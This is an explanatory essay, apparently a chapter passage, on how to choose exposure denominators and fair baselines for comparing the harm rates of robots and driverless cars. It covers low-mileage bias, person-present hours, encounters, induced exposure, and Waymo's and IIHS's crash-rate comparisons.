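People who drive little have more crashes per mile than people who drive a lot. Researchers call the resulting distortion low-mileage bias. Janke (1991), in *Accidents, Mileage, and the Exaggeration of Risk*, argued that it makes teenagers and elderly people look more dangerous than they are. Both groups do much of their driving on congested city streets, while high-mileage drivers drive mostly on freeways, where driving is simpler. Beyond a certain point, someone who drives half as far as another person should therefore expect considerably more than half as many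 accidents.

Langford, Koppel and colleagues surveyed 905 New Zealand drivers aged about 80 and over in *A Re-Assessment of Older Drivers as a Road Safety Risk* (2006).

| Distance per week | Drivers | Crashed in past two years | Crashes per 10 million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km or less | 110 | 11.8% | 568 |
| 21–50 km | 284 | 10.2% | 281 |
| 51–100 km | 301 | 12.0% | 153 |
| 101–200 km | 132 | 12.1% | 78 |
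| More than 200 km | 69 | 15.9% | 61 |

The people who drove least had about nine times the crash rate per kilometre of those who drove most, but a smaller share of them had crashed. The same paper describes a Dutch survey of 47,502 drivers in which most drivers aged 75 and over were safer than younger drivers who drove similar distances.

City streets can't easily explain the whole ninefold gap. Langford and colleagues cite Janke's figure of 2.75 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them. Even if the first group drove only off freeways and the last group only on them, a factor of more than three would remain. Some of that remainder may come from drivers in poor health who drive less because they no longer feel safe.

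Some of the effect may also come from drivers misjudging how far they drive. A person who drives 40 km a week but reports 20 is placed in the lowest-mileage group with double their true crash rate. Langford, Koppel and colleagues acknowledge in *In defence of the low-mileage bias* that all the studies showing the effect relied on drivers' own reports of crashes and driving. *Older driver estimates of driving exposure compared to in-vehicle data* compared reported driving with data from logging devices in the cars of 159 drivers aged 70 or over and found only moderate agreement.

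The street explanation may not apply everywhere either. *Are rural older drivers subject to low‐mileage bias?* used GPS to follow 60 rural drivers, and those who reported driving more miles drove a larger share of them on urban streets, the opposite of the usual pattern.

A hospital might run one delivery robot only at mealtimes, when the corridors are full, and an identical one around the clock. The mealtime robot would probably have more collisions per hour and per mile.

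### When harm doesn't rise in proportion to use

Dividing harm by exposure compares two groups fairly only if harm rises in proportion to exposure, so that twice the driving brings twice the crashes. If harm rises less than proportionally, as it did with traffic on the Michigan roads that Qin and colleagues studied, the rate falls as exposure rises.

Suppose identical robots work at three sites, and the number of injuries each year follows this curve:

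injuries = 2 × √(robot-hours in thousands)

| Robot-hours a year | Injuries | Injuries per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 1 |
| 16,000 | 8 | 0.5 |

The busiest site has a quarter of the quietest site's rate, although the robots and their software are the same. This may be because people who see robots all day learn to keep out of their way. Road users may benefit from a similar effect. Wundersitz and Hutchinson cite Jacobsen's claim that casualties among pedestrians and cyclists rise only as the 0.4 power of the amount of walking or cycling.

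The curve can also make a more dangerous robot look safer. If a new model injures 10 people in 16,000 hours at one site, its rate is about 0.6 per 1,000 hours. An old model that injured 2 people in 1,000 hours has a rate of 2, so the new one looks 69% safer. But if the old model follows the curve above, it would have injured only 8 people in 16,000 hours, so the new model injures 25% more people in the same number of hours.

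Regev, Rolison and Moutari (2018), in *Crash risk by driver age, gender, and time of day*, tried to correct for this using data on British crashes from 2002 to 2012. They first calculated an ordinary rate by dividing crashes by the number of drivers times trips per driver. They then used a new measure of exposure, designed so that the resulting risk would stay level as exposure changed. By the ordinary rate, men aged 17 to 20 were 18.6 times as likely as men in their sixties to have a fatal single-car crash. By the new measure, they were 1.79 times as likely. The same ratio for women fell from 18.8 to 0.94. The age of greatest risk moved to the twenties for men and the thirties for women. Regev and colleagues conclude that ordinary rates exaggerate the risk of the youngest and oldest drivers and of driving at night.

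The adjusted ratio of 1.79 seems too low. The crash data contain 70 fatal single-car crashes by the young men and 19 by the older ones, a ratio of 3.7. There were less than a fifth as many young drivers as older ones, and each made fewer trips. If more driving leads to more crashes at all, adjusting for exposure must raise the ratio above 3.7. A believable figure would be between about 4 and 20.

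The same check works for robots. If harm rises with use but less than proportionally, the fair ratio lies between the ratio of the raw counts, which ignores use, and the ratio of the ordinary rates, which adjusts for it fully. For the new and old models above, these ratios are 5 and 0.3, so we can't tell which model is safer without knowing something about how harm rises with use. It is simplest to compare models at sites where they run for similar numbers of hours.

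### Per resident, per worker and per hour worked

Some rates divide harm by people instead of activity. In March 2026, the Bloomberg column *US Roads Look a Lot Safer If You Use This Metric* (Zipper, 2026) revived an argument about which kind of rate to use for road deaths. Nearly 40,000 people died on US roads in 2024, or almost 12 per 100,000 residents, more than twice the rate in Australia or South Korea. *How road deaths are counted and why the math matters* (Donnelly, 2026) explains that differences between countries look smaller per kilometre driven. Donnelly reports that Zipper likens the per-distance rate to counting cancer deaths per cigarette smoked.

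Comparing deaths per resident is a good way to judge how much danger a transport system brings to the people who live with it. If everyone in a country drove twice as far at the same risk per mile, deaths per resident would double. But somebody judging a car or a road design needs to know the risk for a given amount of driving. FOX 4's *IIHS data reveals wide gap in per capita traffic fatality rates* (2026) reports 25.6 deaths per 100,000 residents in Mississippi and 4.7 in Rhode Island, and also compares states by miles driven because they differ in how much people need to drive.

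A city council that licenses delivery robots needs both rates. If the fleet grows tenfold and injuries per mile halve, the robots have improved, but they injure five times as many residents.

Workplace statisticians have a similar choice between workers and hours. Injury statistics usually give a rate per 10,000 workers, according to Nakajima, Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous*, a review of how roboticists describe unpleasant work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics used a per-worker rate for deaths until 2007, but considers hours more accurate because part-time workers spend less time at risk. Its formula is now

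deaths per 100,000 full-time workers = deaths ÷ hours worked × 200,000,000

The 200 million is the number of hours that 100,000 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. For 2007, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' rate was 3.8 deaths per 100,000 workers by the old method, while ISHN, a trade magazine, gives 4.0 per 100,000 full-time equivalents. The bureau's *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026) gives the latest figure, 3.3 for 2024.

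These rates can mislead when robots replace workers. Suppose a warehouse has 100 full-time workers and 10 injuries a year, and after bringing in robots it has 20 full-time workers and 4 injuries a year. Injuries have fallen by 60%, but the rates per worker and per hour worked have doubled. The owner could fairly report the drop in injuries as progress, even though the remaining workers would have grounds to complain about the higher rate.

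A harm rate per robot owned would make a home robot that runs for an hour a day look much safer than an identical one that runs for 20 hours a day in a hotel.

### Failures per hour and failures per demand

For safety functions such as emergency stops and speed limiters, engineers use the probability of failure per demand if the function rarely has to act, and dangerous failures per hour if it acts all the time. The number of demands turns the first measure into a rate over time:

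hazardous events per year = demands per year × probability of failure per demand

If an emergency stop fails on 1 press in 1,000 and workers press it twice a year, it will fail about once in 500 years. A laser scanner that slows a robot whenever someone approaches might have to respond 50 times a day. With the same probability of failure, it would fail to slow the robot about every 20 days. In practice, the next person may approach within minutes of the scanner breaking, so how often it breaks matters more than its probability of failure per approach. Lundteigen and Rausand put safety functions in machinery into the high-demand or continuous group, along with railway signals.

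The choice of measure can change how reliable a function has to be. In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) give the example of a system that opens a valve when gas pressure gets too high, with a mechanical device as backup. They allow one hazardous event in 10,000 years. If the valve has to open twice a year, the system can fail at most 1 time in 200, which puts it in the second of four reliability grades. If the valve has to open 20 times a year, the system can fail at most 1 time in 2,000 and has to meet the stricter third grade.

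The permitted number of failures per hour doesn't depend on how often the valve has to open. With the same figures, it is about one per million hours, which meets only the first, least strict grade. Lundteigen and colleagues point out that the standard for process plants, IEC 61511, allows either measure for functions with more than one demand a year and gives no guidance on choosing between them.

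A buyer of robots should ask how often each safety function had to act in the supplier's tests. A protective stop with no failures in 10,000 hours is weak evidence of safety if nobody came near the robot.

### What counts as a robot-hour

Distance is a sensible unit for a delivery robot but means little for a robot arm that stays in one place. Adding up the metres its gripper travels would count a metre across an empty table the same as a metre past someone's face. Hours apply to both machines, and the European Union also uses them in its guideline figure for automated cars, 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation.

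However, counting idle hours lowers the rate. If an arm is switched on for 24 hours a day but moves for only 6, its harm rate per switched-on hour is a quarter of its rate per moving hour. Counting pauses while an AI model works out the next movement also lowers the rate, as does counting a driverless car's empty hours when measuring harm to passengers. It seems best to divide by the hours in which the robot is moving or could start moving without a person's command, and to publish the moving hours separately.

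Working slowly also makes a robot look safer per hour, because it completes fewer tasks in each hour. If slowing down really makes the robot safer, its rate of harm per task will also fall.

Combining quiet and busy hours can reverse a ranking. Wundersitz and Hutchinson show this with invented crash figures for two districts. The table adapts their numbers to two robots, C and D, with harm events that include injuries and broken stock.

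| | Robot C | Robot D |
|---|---|---|
| Someone within reach | 40 events in 20,000 hours | 6 events in 2,000 hours |
| Rate per 1,000 hours | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Nobody within reach | 2 events in 2,000 hours | 30 events in 20,000 hours |
| Rate per 1,000 hours | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| All hours | 42 events in 22,000 hours | 36 events in 22,000 hours |
| Rate per 1,000 hours | 1.9 | 1.6 |

C is safer than D both near people and away from them, but D has the lower overall harm rate because it spends most of its time away from people.

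### Person-present hours

Person-present hours exclude the time a robot spends alone. An operator can calculate them from the times when the first person enters a fixed zone around the robot and the last person leaves.

The edge of the zone has to be the same for every robot in a comparison, or at least follow the same rule, such as the farthest point the robot could touch before stopping. If one supplier doubles the radius of a circular zone, the zone covers four times the area. Where people are few and evenly spread, the robot would record about four times as many person-present hours, and its injury rate would fall to about a quarter.

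Person-present hours don't depend on how many people are present. If an average of 1.5 people were present during robot B's 600 person-present hours, those hours would amount to 900 person-hours. B's 6 injuries would be 10 per 1,000 person-present hours but only 6.7 per 1,000 person-hours. The rate per person-hour is closer to the risk one worker runs by standing beside B for an hour, while the rate per person-present hour is better for judging how B behaves around people. The Catalan study's argument for counting people's hours would support using person-hours. An operator who logs the number of people present can report both rates.

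### Encounters

Time near a robot is a poor measure of exposure when people only walk past. If 100 people pass a hospital robot and each spends 5 seconds within reach, their time adds up to about 8 minutes. A worker who shares a bench with a robot arm all day adds 8 hours. If the danger comes mainly from the moment when two paths cross, the hospital robot has had many more chances to hurt somebody, but a single collision will give it a very high rate per person-present hour.

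An encounter is a better unit for the corridor. It starts when a person enters the zone and ends when that person leaves. The operator needs a rule for people who step in and out, such as treating two visits less than ten seconds apart as one. Otherwise, a person shifting from foot to foot at the edge could produce dozens of encounters.

harm rate per encounter = harm events involving people ÷ encounters

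Road-safety researchers already measure pedestrian exposure in a similar way. Wundersitz and Hutchinson recommend measuring road crossings separately from walking along the footpath, because crossing is riskier. Crossing an empty road is safe, so one proposal they describe multiplies the number of crossings by the traffic flow. Another uses the time a pedestrian spends on the road, because an older person may take much longer to cross.

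A warehouse without sensors could make a similar estimate, but it has to work aisle by aisle, multiplying the number of people who use each aisle by the number of robots that do. Wundersitz and Hutchinson give an example of what goes wrong otherwise, and the table applies their numbers to two warehouse layouts.

| People × robots per hour | Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Aisle 1 | 10 × 50 = 500 | 25 × 25 = 625 |
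| Aisle 2 | 50 × 10 = 500 | 25 × 25 = 625 |
| Sum of the two aisles | 1,000 | 1,250 |
| Building totals multiplied | 60 × 60 = 3,600 | 50 × 50 = 2,500 |

People and robots have more chances to meet in Layout 2 than in Layout 1, which mostly keeps them in different aisles. The building totals suggest the opposite because they don't reflect this separation.

Rates per encounter and per person-present hour don't reflect the harm a robot avoids by waiting for people to leave, or a model avoids by declining tasks near people, so the operator should also publish a rate per working hour. *Pedestrian injuries in collisions with pedal cycles* also used two denominators, the volume of traffic and the time people spent travelling, because each has weaknesses that the other may offset.

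### Logging who is near

Asking people how long they spent near a robot would probably give poor data. FHWA's *Exposure Analysis at Areawide Levels* warns that people may overestimate their walking time in travel surveys. Sensors should give better data, and many mobile robots already carry a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby objects many times a second. Software can record when something enters the zone, how close it comes and when it leaves.

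A scanner at ankle height may register a trolley as a person, or count two people walking together as one. A camera makes fewer such errors but records faces and, in a home, possibly much more private things. A radio tag in a worker's badge is more reliable still, although visitors and children won't be wearing one. The tag can show whether the same person keeps getting bumped, but it also lets the employer see how long that person spent at each station and when they took a break.

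Even a log without images can be sensitive, because the hours when nobody came near a home robot are a fairly good guide to when the house is empty. One solution is to process the images on the robot, delete them at once and send the operator only weekly totals of hours and encounters. When an injury occurs, the robot could keep the images from the minute before it so that investigators can see what happened.

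The operator could also log a sample instead of everything. Wundersitz and Hutchinson suggested in 2008 giving a random sample of teenagers an iPhone to track their driving. A warehouse could film a few randomly chosen shifts each month, with the workers' agreement, and use the footage to estimate person-present hours for the whole fleet. The shifts have to be random, because a manager who picks them may avoid the busiest ones.

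Better detection also lowers a harm rate. If a software update lets a robot detect people it used to miss, it records more encounters while causing the same number of injuries. The operator should test the old and new software on the same recordings and correct the earlier encounter totals before claiming an improvement.

### Inferring exposure from collisions

When nobody has logged hours or encounters, collisions can give a rough measure of exposure, because the more a vehicle is on the road, the more often somebody else runs into it. Researchers call this method induced exposure, and Janke recommended it as a fairer way to correct accident rates than dividing by miles.

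Wundersitz and Hutchinson describe a version from 1964 that avoids judging who caused each crash. It assumes that the driver is always responsible for a single-vehicle crash, and that every two-vehicle crash has one responsible driver and one innocent driver. It also assumes that a group's share of the responsible drivers is the same in both kinds of crash. If S is the group's share of single-vehicle crashes and T is its share of all the vehicles in two-vehicle crashes, then its share of innocent drivers is 2T − S, and

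over-involvement ratio = S ÷ (2T − S)

Suppose one model of driverless forklift accounts for 20% of the single-vehicle crashes in a large depot and 15% of the vehicles in two-vehicle crashes. Its share of innocent parties is 2 × 15% − 20%, or 10%. Dividing the 20% by this 10% gives 2, so the model causes twice as many crashes as expected from its presence in the depot.

The weakest assumption is that the same faults cause single-vehicle and two-vehicle crashes. Wundersitz and Hutchinson give the example of speeding on an empty road, which leads to single-vehicle crashes, and pulling out into a small gap in traffic, which leads to two-vehicle ones. They also note that in some real data the ratio of single-vehicle to two-vehicle crashes is higher than the model allows. Judging fault in each collision avoids the assumption, but it is slow and subjective.

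Comparisons with distances recorded in vehicle registers suggest that the most useful groups of innocent vehicles are those hit from behind and those whose drivers weren't at fault. Even these groups are biased, because large vehicles appear in them less often than their mileage would predict and vehicles with young owners appear more often.

For robots and driverless cars, the bias could be worse, because their behaviour affects how often others hit them. A car that brakes sharply for no reason gets hit from behind more often. Induced exposure counts those extra collisions as extra driving, which lowers the car's apparent risk. Conversely, a robot that is good at dodging careless forklift drivers looks riskier than it is. Suppose it causes 10 collisions and others cause 5, a ratio of 2. If new software lets it avoid 3 of those 5, the ratio rises to 5, even though the robot is in fewer collisions.

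Collisions with parked robots avoid most of this bias, since a parked robot can't brake or dodge. They are most useful for checking logged hours. If a log records two models as parked for the same number of hours in the same aisles, but forklifts hit one of them three times as often, the operator should check whether the hours are right before comparing the models' harm rates.

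## Choosing a fair baseline

Even with accurate logs, two harm rates in the same unit may not be comparable, because some miles and hours are more dangerous than others. A baseline is the harm rate of the people or machines that an analyst compares the agent with, and it should come from conditions similar to the agent's.

Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026) reports how human drivers' crash rates vary by city, road type and time of day. On surface streets (roads other than freeways), drivers in Memphis have 8.4 times the fatal-crash rate of drivers in Boston. Across the 50 largest US urban areas, the rate on surface streets is 2.3 times the rate on freeways. In the places where Waymo operates, human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are 2 to 5 times the average on weekdays and 2.5 to 6 times on weekends. Only 1.5% of human mileage falls in those hours, so they barely affect the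 average human rate. Waymo drives about four times as large a share of its miles in those hours.

### Standardising the baseline

The usual remedy is to work out what the baseline rate would have been if people had worked in the same conditions as the agent:

standardised baseline = Σ(share of the agent's exposure in condition i × baseline rate in condition i)

This weighted sum is like the one for harm per ordinary task, but it uses human rates. In this invented example, a driverless van does a much larger share of its driving downtown at night than people do.

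| | Quiet streets by day | Downtown at night | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of miles | 90% | 10% | |
| Human crashes per million miles | 1 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Van's share of miles | 50% | 50% | |
| Van's crashes per million miles | 0.8 | 4 | 2.4 |

The van is safer than people in both conditions, but its overall rate is 60% higher than theirs. This is the same kind of reversal as with robots C and D. If people drove half their miles downtown at night, as the van does, their rate would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 6, or 3.5. The van's rate is 31% lower than that.

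An analyst could also apply the human shares to the van's rates. The van would then have 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 4, or 1.12 crashes per million miles, which is 25% below the human rate of 1.5. This is the reduction if the van took over all human driving at its present rates, while the 31% describes its effect where it works now. Applying the van's shares to the human rates is usually more practical for a new machine, because the machine may have too few harm events in some conditions to give a reliable rate.

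Because each fleet gets its own baseline, the percentages can't be used to rank fleets. A second van with the same two crash rates, but working only on quiet streets, would be just 20% below its baseline.

The baseline should also be matched on conditions that come with the job, such as the place and the hour. Matching on speed, for example, would leave the safety benefit of a van's slow driving out of the comparison.

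### Waymo's adjustments for place and time

Waymo calculated the 82% reduction in injury crashes described earlier by comparing its 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 with human driving on surface streets in the same cities. Its vehicles had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or worse, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21, or about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance.

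| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The overall human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles is a baseline standardised to Waymo's mileage in each city. Multiplying each city's human rate by Waymo's miles there and adding the results gives 1,024 expected injury crashes. Dividing that by Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles gives 3.77 per million.

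Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does, so the differences in the last column come mostly from the baseline. If Waymo compared its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers, the reduction would be 66% instead of 90%.

Waymo also standardises the human rate within each city, using a method that Chen, Scanlon and colleagues developed at the company (*Dynamic Benchmarks*, 2024). They divide the map into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres and calculate a human crash rate for each from police records and traffic estimates. They then weight each cell's rate by the share of Waymo's miles driven there. In San Francisco, this raised the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, a factor of 1.38. The factor was 1.14 in Phoenix and 1.21 in Los Angeles.

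The adjustment doesn't always favour Waymo. Its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mostly in the Sunset, a district with fewer human crashes per mile than the rest of the city. The factor was below 1 at that point, so a comparison with the city average would have made Waymo look safer than it was. The factor rose above 1 as the service spread to busier districts. A company that publishes results from a cautious launch should make this adjustment from the start.

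Chen and colleagues adjusted separately for time of day in San Francisco, using human data from 2016. The last column of the table compares the rate of police-reported crashes in each period with the all-day average.

| Time of day | Waymo's share of miles | Human share of miles | Human crash rate (average = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
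| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Weighting the last column by Waymo's shares gives about 1.08, close to the factor of 1.07 that the researchers report. The factor is probably too small, because the last period combines early evening with the most dangerous hours of the night. Wide categories and large map cells tend to hide differences in exposure.

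*Do time of day and day of week matter* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) used more detailed traffic data to match place, hour and day of the week together. It found that people who drove where and when Waymo does would have 1.41 to 1.71 times the average human crash rate, depending on the type of crash. Over 127 million miles, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than this adjusted baseline and 90% fewer crashes with a serious or fatal injury. Without the adjustment, the 82% reduction would have been between 69% and 75%.

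The factor of 1.41 to 1.71 shouldn't be applied to the 3.77 on Waymo's safety page, because that figure is already adjusted for place. It isn't adjusted for time of day, so in that respect the page probably understates Waymo's advantage.

Matching by time also changes which people are in the baseline. A larger share of drivers are drunk or exhausted at 2 a.m. than at noon. Suppose drunk drivers account for 20% of the miles on a street at that hour and crash at ten times the sober rate. The average rate is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10, or 2.8 times the sober rate, so a driverless car as safe as a sober driver would look 64% safer than average. It makes sense to credit the car with that difference if its passengers would otherwise have driven home drunk, but not if they would have taken a taxi. This matters for Waymo's results because 189 of the 359 injury crashes it estimates its cars avoided over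 the 127 million miles would have happened between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m.

### The RAVE checklist

*RAVE checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) gives fifteen recommendations for comparing the crash records of driverless cars and human drivers. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. The checklist came out of a January 2024 meeting, and its authors work for Waymo, its former rival Cruise, insurers, universities and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US car insurers.

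On exposure, the checklist advises researchers to list the factors that affect crash risk, then check how strong each effect is and how much the factor differs between the two groups. Even a factor that raises risk a lot can be ignored if both groups encounter it equally often. Otherwise, researchers can restrict the data to shared conditions, reweight the baseline, or report each condition separately. They should also publish a table describing both groups so readers can look for differences the researchers missed.

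Where some bias is likely to remain, the checklist recommends testing how much the result depends on the assumptions, or choosing assumptions that make the driverless car look worse. The second option gives a lower bound on how safe the car is, which is useful when deciding whether to release it. But repeated cautious assumptions could delay a machine that would have prevented injuries.

The checklist also warns against comparing tow-aways, because a small impact can disable a driverless car's sensors so that it needs a tow when an ordinary car could drive off. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 791 crashes in which only the driverless or supervised automated car needed a tow, against 159 in which the other vehicle did. Counting every collision that stops a warehouse robot could create the same problem, because a robot may stop after a light knock that a forklift driver would ignore.

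A comparison that follows the checklist can still be wrong. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) points out that dividing by exposure is only a first step, because the result also depends on how researchers build the human baseline.

### The insurance institute's study

In July 2026, IIHS published *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a comparison that uses Waymo's mileage but a different baseline. The researchers started with 977 crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed those that weren't on public roads, weren't really crashes, or happened with the automation off, and two that were described in too little detail. This left 736 crashes from all companies.

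The researchers then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes. Of these, 89 involved Waymo cars, and 64 of those cars had no human driver. Those 64 crashes over about 50 million driverless miles give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
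|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, all police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% |
| IIHS, injury crashes | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |
| Waymo, injury crashes | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Most of the gap between 68% and 82% comes from damage-only crashes, which IIHS includes in its main figure. For injury crashes, the two studies report almost the same reduction, even though both of Waymo's rates are about two and a half times IIHS's. Waymo counts any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues leave out cases such as someone who complained of pain but left the scene. Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for unreported crashes and gives more weight to busy areas. These choices raise both rates by similar factors, so they have little effect on the percentage reduction.

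These differences don't cancel out in San Francisco, where IIHS found Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes to be only 35% lower than the human rate (1.56 against 2.40 per million miles). The human baseline covers the whole urban area, including Oakland. Chen and colleagues put the human rate at 8.08 for the places in San Francisco where Waymo drives, which would make Waymo's rate 81% lower. Some California police agencies also send the state few or no records of damage-only crashes, which lowers the human rate. For injury crashes alone, the IIHS figures give a 76% reduction in San Francisco, although Waymo had only five.

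IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a Waymo crash rate in Austin 4% higher than that of human drivers, while the paper reports 3% because of rounding. Waymo had two crashes there in 555,000 miles, and average drivers would have had 1.93.

Teoh and colleagues didn't weight the cities by Waymo's mileage either. Los Angeles supplies 41% of the human miles in their total but only 10% of Waymo's. Applying the standardisation formula to their city rates makes little difference, lowering the human baseline from 4.06 to 3.84 and the reduction from 68% to 67%. They couldn't adjust for time of day because they had no mileage by time of day. It was dark in 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of the human ones, which could mean that Waymo does more of its driving at night, that it does relatively worse at night, or both.

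The result depends more on how the researchers judged the descriptions. Of 372 driverless Waymo crashes, they excluded 308 as too minor to report. If they had counted 139 of those, or 45%, Waymo's rate would have equalled the human rate. They probably didn't misjudge that many, but the 68% reduction could easily be off by several points. As a check, they looked at police involvement, which they found in 16% of the crashes marked "no", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 68% of those marked "yes". They take this as a sign that their count is, if anything, too high. But these shares imply about 180 crashes with police involvement, more than the 159 they counted, so the check doesn't really support that conclusion.

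Neither study gives a rate for other companies, because only Waymo publishes enough mileage data. Jang works without mileage by comparing the mix of crash types, and finds that single-vehicle crashes make up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. This comparison can help engineers find weaknesses, but a fleet with a reassuring mix could still crash too often.

### Cars with nobody inside

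A driverless car often travels empty, for example on its way to pick someone up. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 crashed Waymo cars, or 48%, had nobody inside. This is a share of crashed cars, not of miles. Waymo doesn't publish its mileage by occupancy, so the share of miles driven empty is unknown.

Empty cars lower the injury rate because there are fewer people to hurt. Among the 31 empty cars, 81% were in crashes that only damaged property, compared with 55% of the 33 occupied ones. Jang found a similar pattern in 167 driverless crashes, including some involving Cruise cars. Someone was hurt in 13.8% of the crashes with an empty car, 43.8% of those with an occupied one, and 65.6% of those with a human driver. Leaving out the empty cars closes about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human crashes, though empty cars may also drive at quieter times or on easier routes.

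That 42% applies to how often a crash injures someone, not to how often cars crash. If all the driverless cars in Jang's sample had been as likely to be in an injury crash as the occupied ones, the share with an injury would have risen from 28.1% to 43.8%, a factor of 1.56. As a rough estimate, multiplying Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles by that factor gives about 1.04, still 72% below the human rate.

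Waymo argues that empty cars can't explain most of its lower injury rate, because crashes with an airbag deployment, which don't depend on occupancy, are also 82% less frequent. This is fairly strong evidence that its cars avoid hard impacts as well as injuries.

Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. A city wants to know how many people get hurt, so an empty seat counts as a benefit. Estimating a passenger's risk of riding requires the miles driven with passengers and the injuries to those passengers.

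Empty trips also add traffic. At Waymo's rates, its cars would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. Waymo says total mileage would have to rise by more than 80%, but this doesn't follow from its crash rates. If a trip replaces no human driving, every mile adds some risk.

A driverless forklift has no driver to crush when it tips over, so it could tip over as often as a forklift with a driver and still injure fewer people. A warehouse manager can count the reduction in injuries as a benefit, but an engineer should also compare the number of tip-overs.

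### Whom to compare with

Even a baseline from the same streets and hours requires choosing which group of people or machines to compare against. Changing Lanes' newsletter article *Better Than Whom?* attributes disagreements about driverless cars partly to developers, critics and regulators using different benchmarks.

The most common baseline is the average person. This comparison shows how injuries change when a machine replaces the current mix of people, including those who are drunk, distracted or reckless. Teoh and colleagues defend it as simple and timely, but stress that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't by itself make a driverless car "safe".

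A careful driver is a more demanding baseline than the average driver. Suppose 2% of all miles are driven drunk, at ten times the sober crash rate. The average crash rate is then 18% above the sober rate, so a car with 82% fewer crashes per mile than average has 79% fewer than sober drivers. A car with only 10% fewer crashes than average has about 6% more than sober drivers.

Some laws refer to a competent and careful driver. A careful driver's rate is hard to measure on real roads because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo instead uses a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022) reports that the company's system avoided collisions better than this model in simulated tests. These tests measure the response to a danger that has already appeared, so they capture little of a system's ability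 to avoid danger in the first place.

Passing a driving test wouldn't be enough. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) points out that the road test checks only basic skills in normal driving, not how someone handles an imminent crash or a failing vehicle.

Professionals are the natural comparison for a machine that does paid work, but data on them are limited. Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who had one crash per 15,414 miles, or about 65 per million. That is 11 times the rate of 5.86 per million that Chen and colleagues calculated from police records for all drivers in the city. Ride-hail drivers are unlikely to be that much worse, so most of the difference probably comes from minor contacts that are never reported to the police. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless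 Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also criticises Cruise's estimate for assumptions that made the human drivers look worse than they were. Waymo says that no public data give both crashes and mileage for taxi or ride-hail drivers across a wide range of crash severities.

The baseline can also be an earlier version of the same system or a rival system, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues mention in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*. An insurance study that Waymo cites compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety features than older ones. Waymo had 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than these newer cars and 92% fewer than all human-driven cars, so the choice of baseline made little difference in that study.

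The fairest comparison is usually with whoever or whatever would otherwise do the work. For a warehouse buying driverless forklifts, the baseline is its own trained drivers, not the average adult. If a robot arm replaces one behind a fence, the baseline is the fenced arm, which may hardly ever touch anyone. For a person with a severe tremor who wants help carrying hot pans, the baseline is that person carrying the pans alone, or a carer doing it if one is available.

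### Baselines for warehouses and homes

Official workplace statistics are a reasonable starting point for warehouse operators. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes injury and illness rates per 100 full-time workers for each industry, including warehousing. At 2,000 hours a year per worker, a rate of 5 equals 25 cases per million hours.

But these statistics record who got hurt, whereas a robot's harm rate counts the people the robot hurts. Many warehouse injuries are strains from lifting, and a robot that does the lifting will prevent them without being any better at avoiding people. A full comparison would count the injuries workers suffer or cause to others while doing the job, and the robot's injuries to bystanders and to the people who load it, repair it and free it when it gets stuck. Comparing only bystander injuries would leave out the lifting injuries the robot prevents and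 the repair injuries it adds.

Official figures count deaths and injuries involving forklifts, but not the hours people spend driving them or working near them. No national source gives human injuries per pallet moved or per order picked. A company can calculate these rates from its own incident and order records, provided it logs minor injuries and broken stock as carefully for people as for robots.

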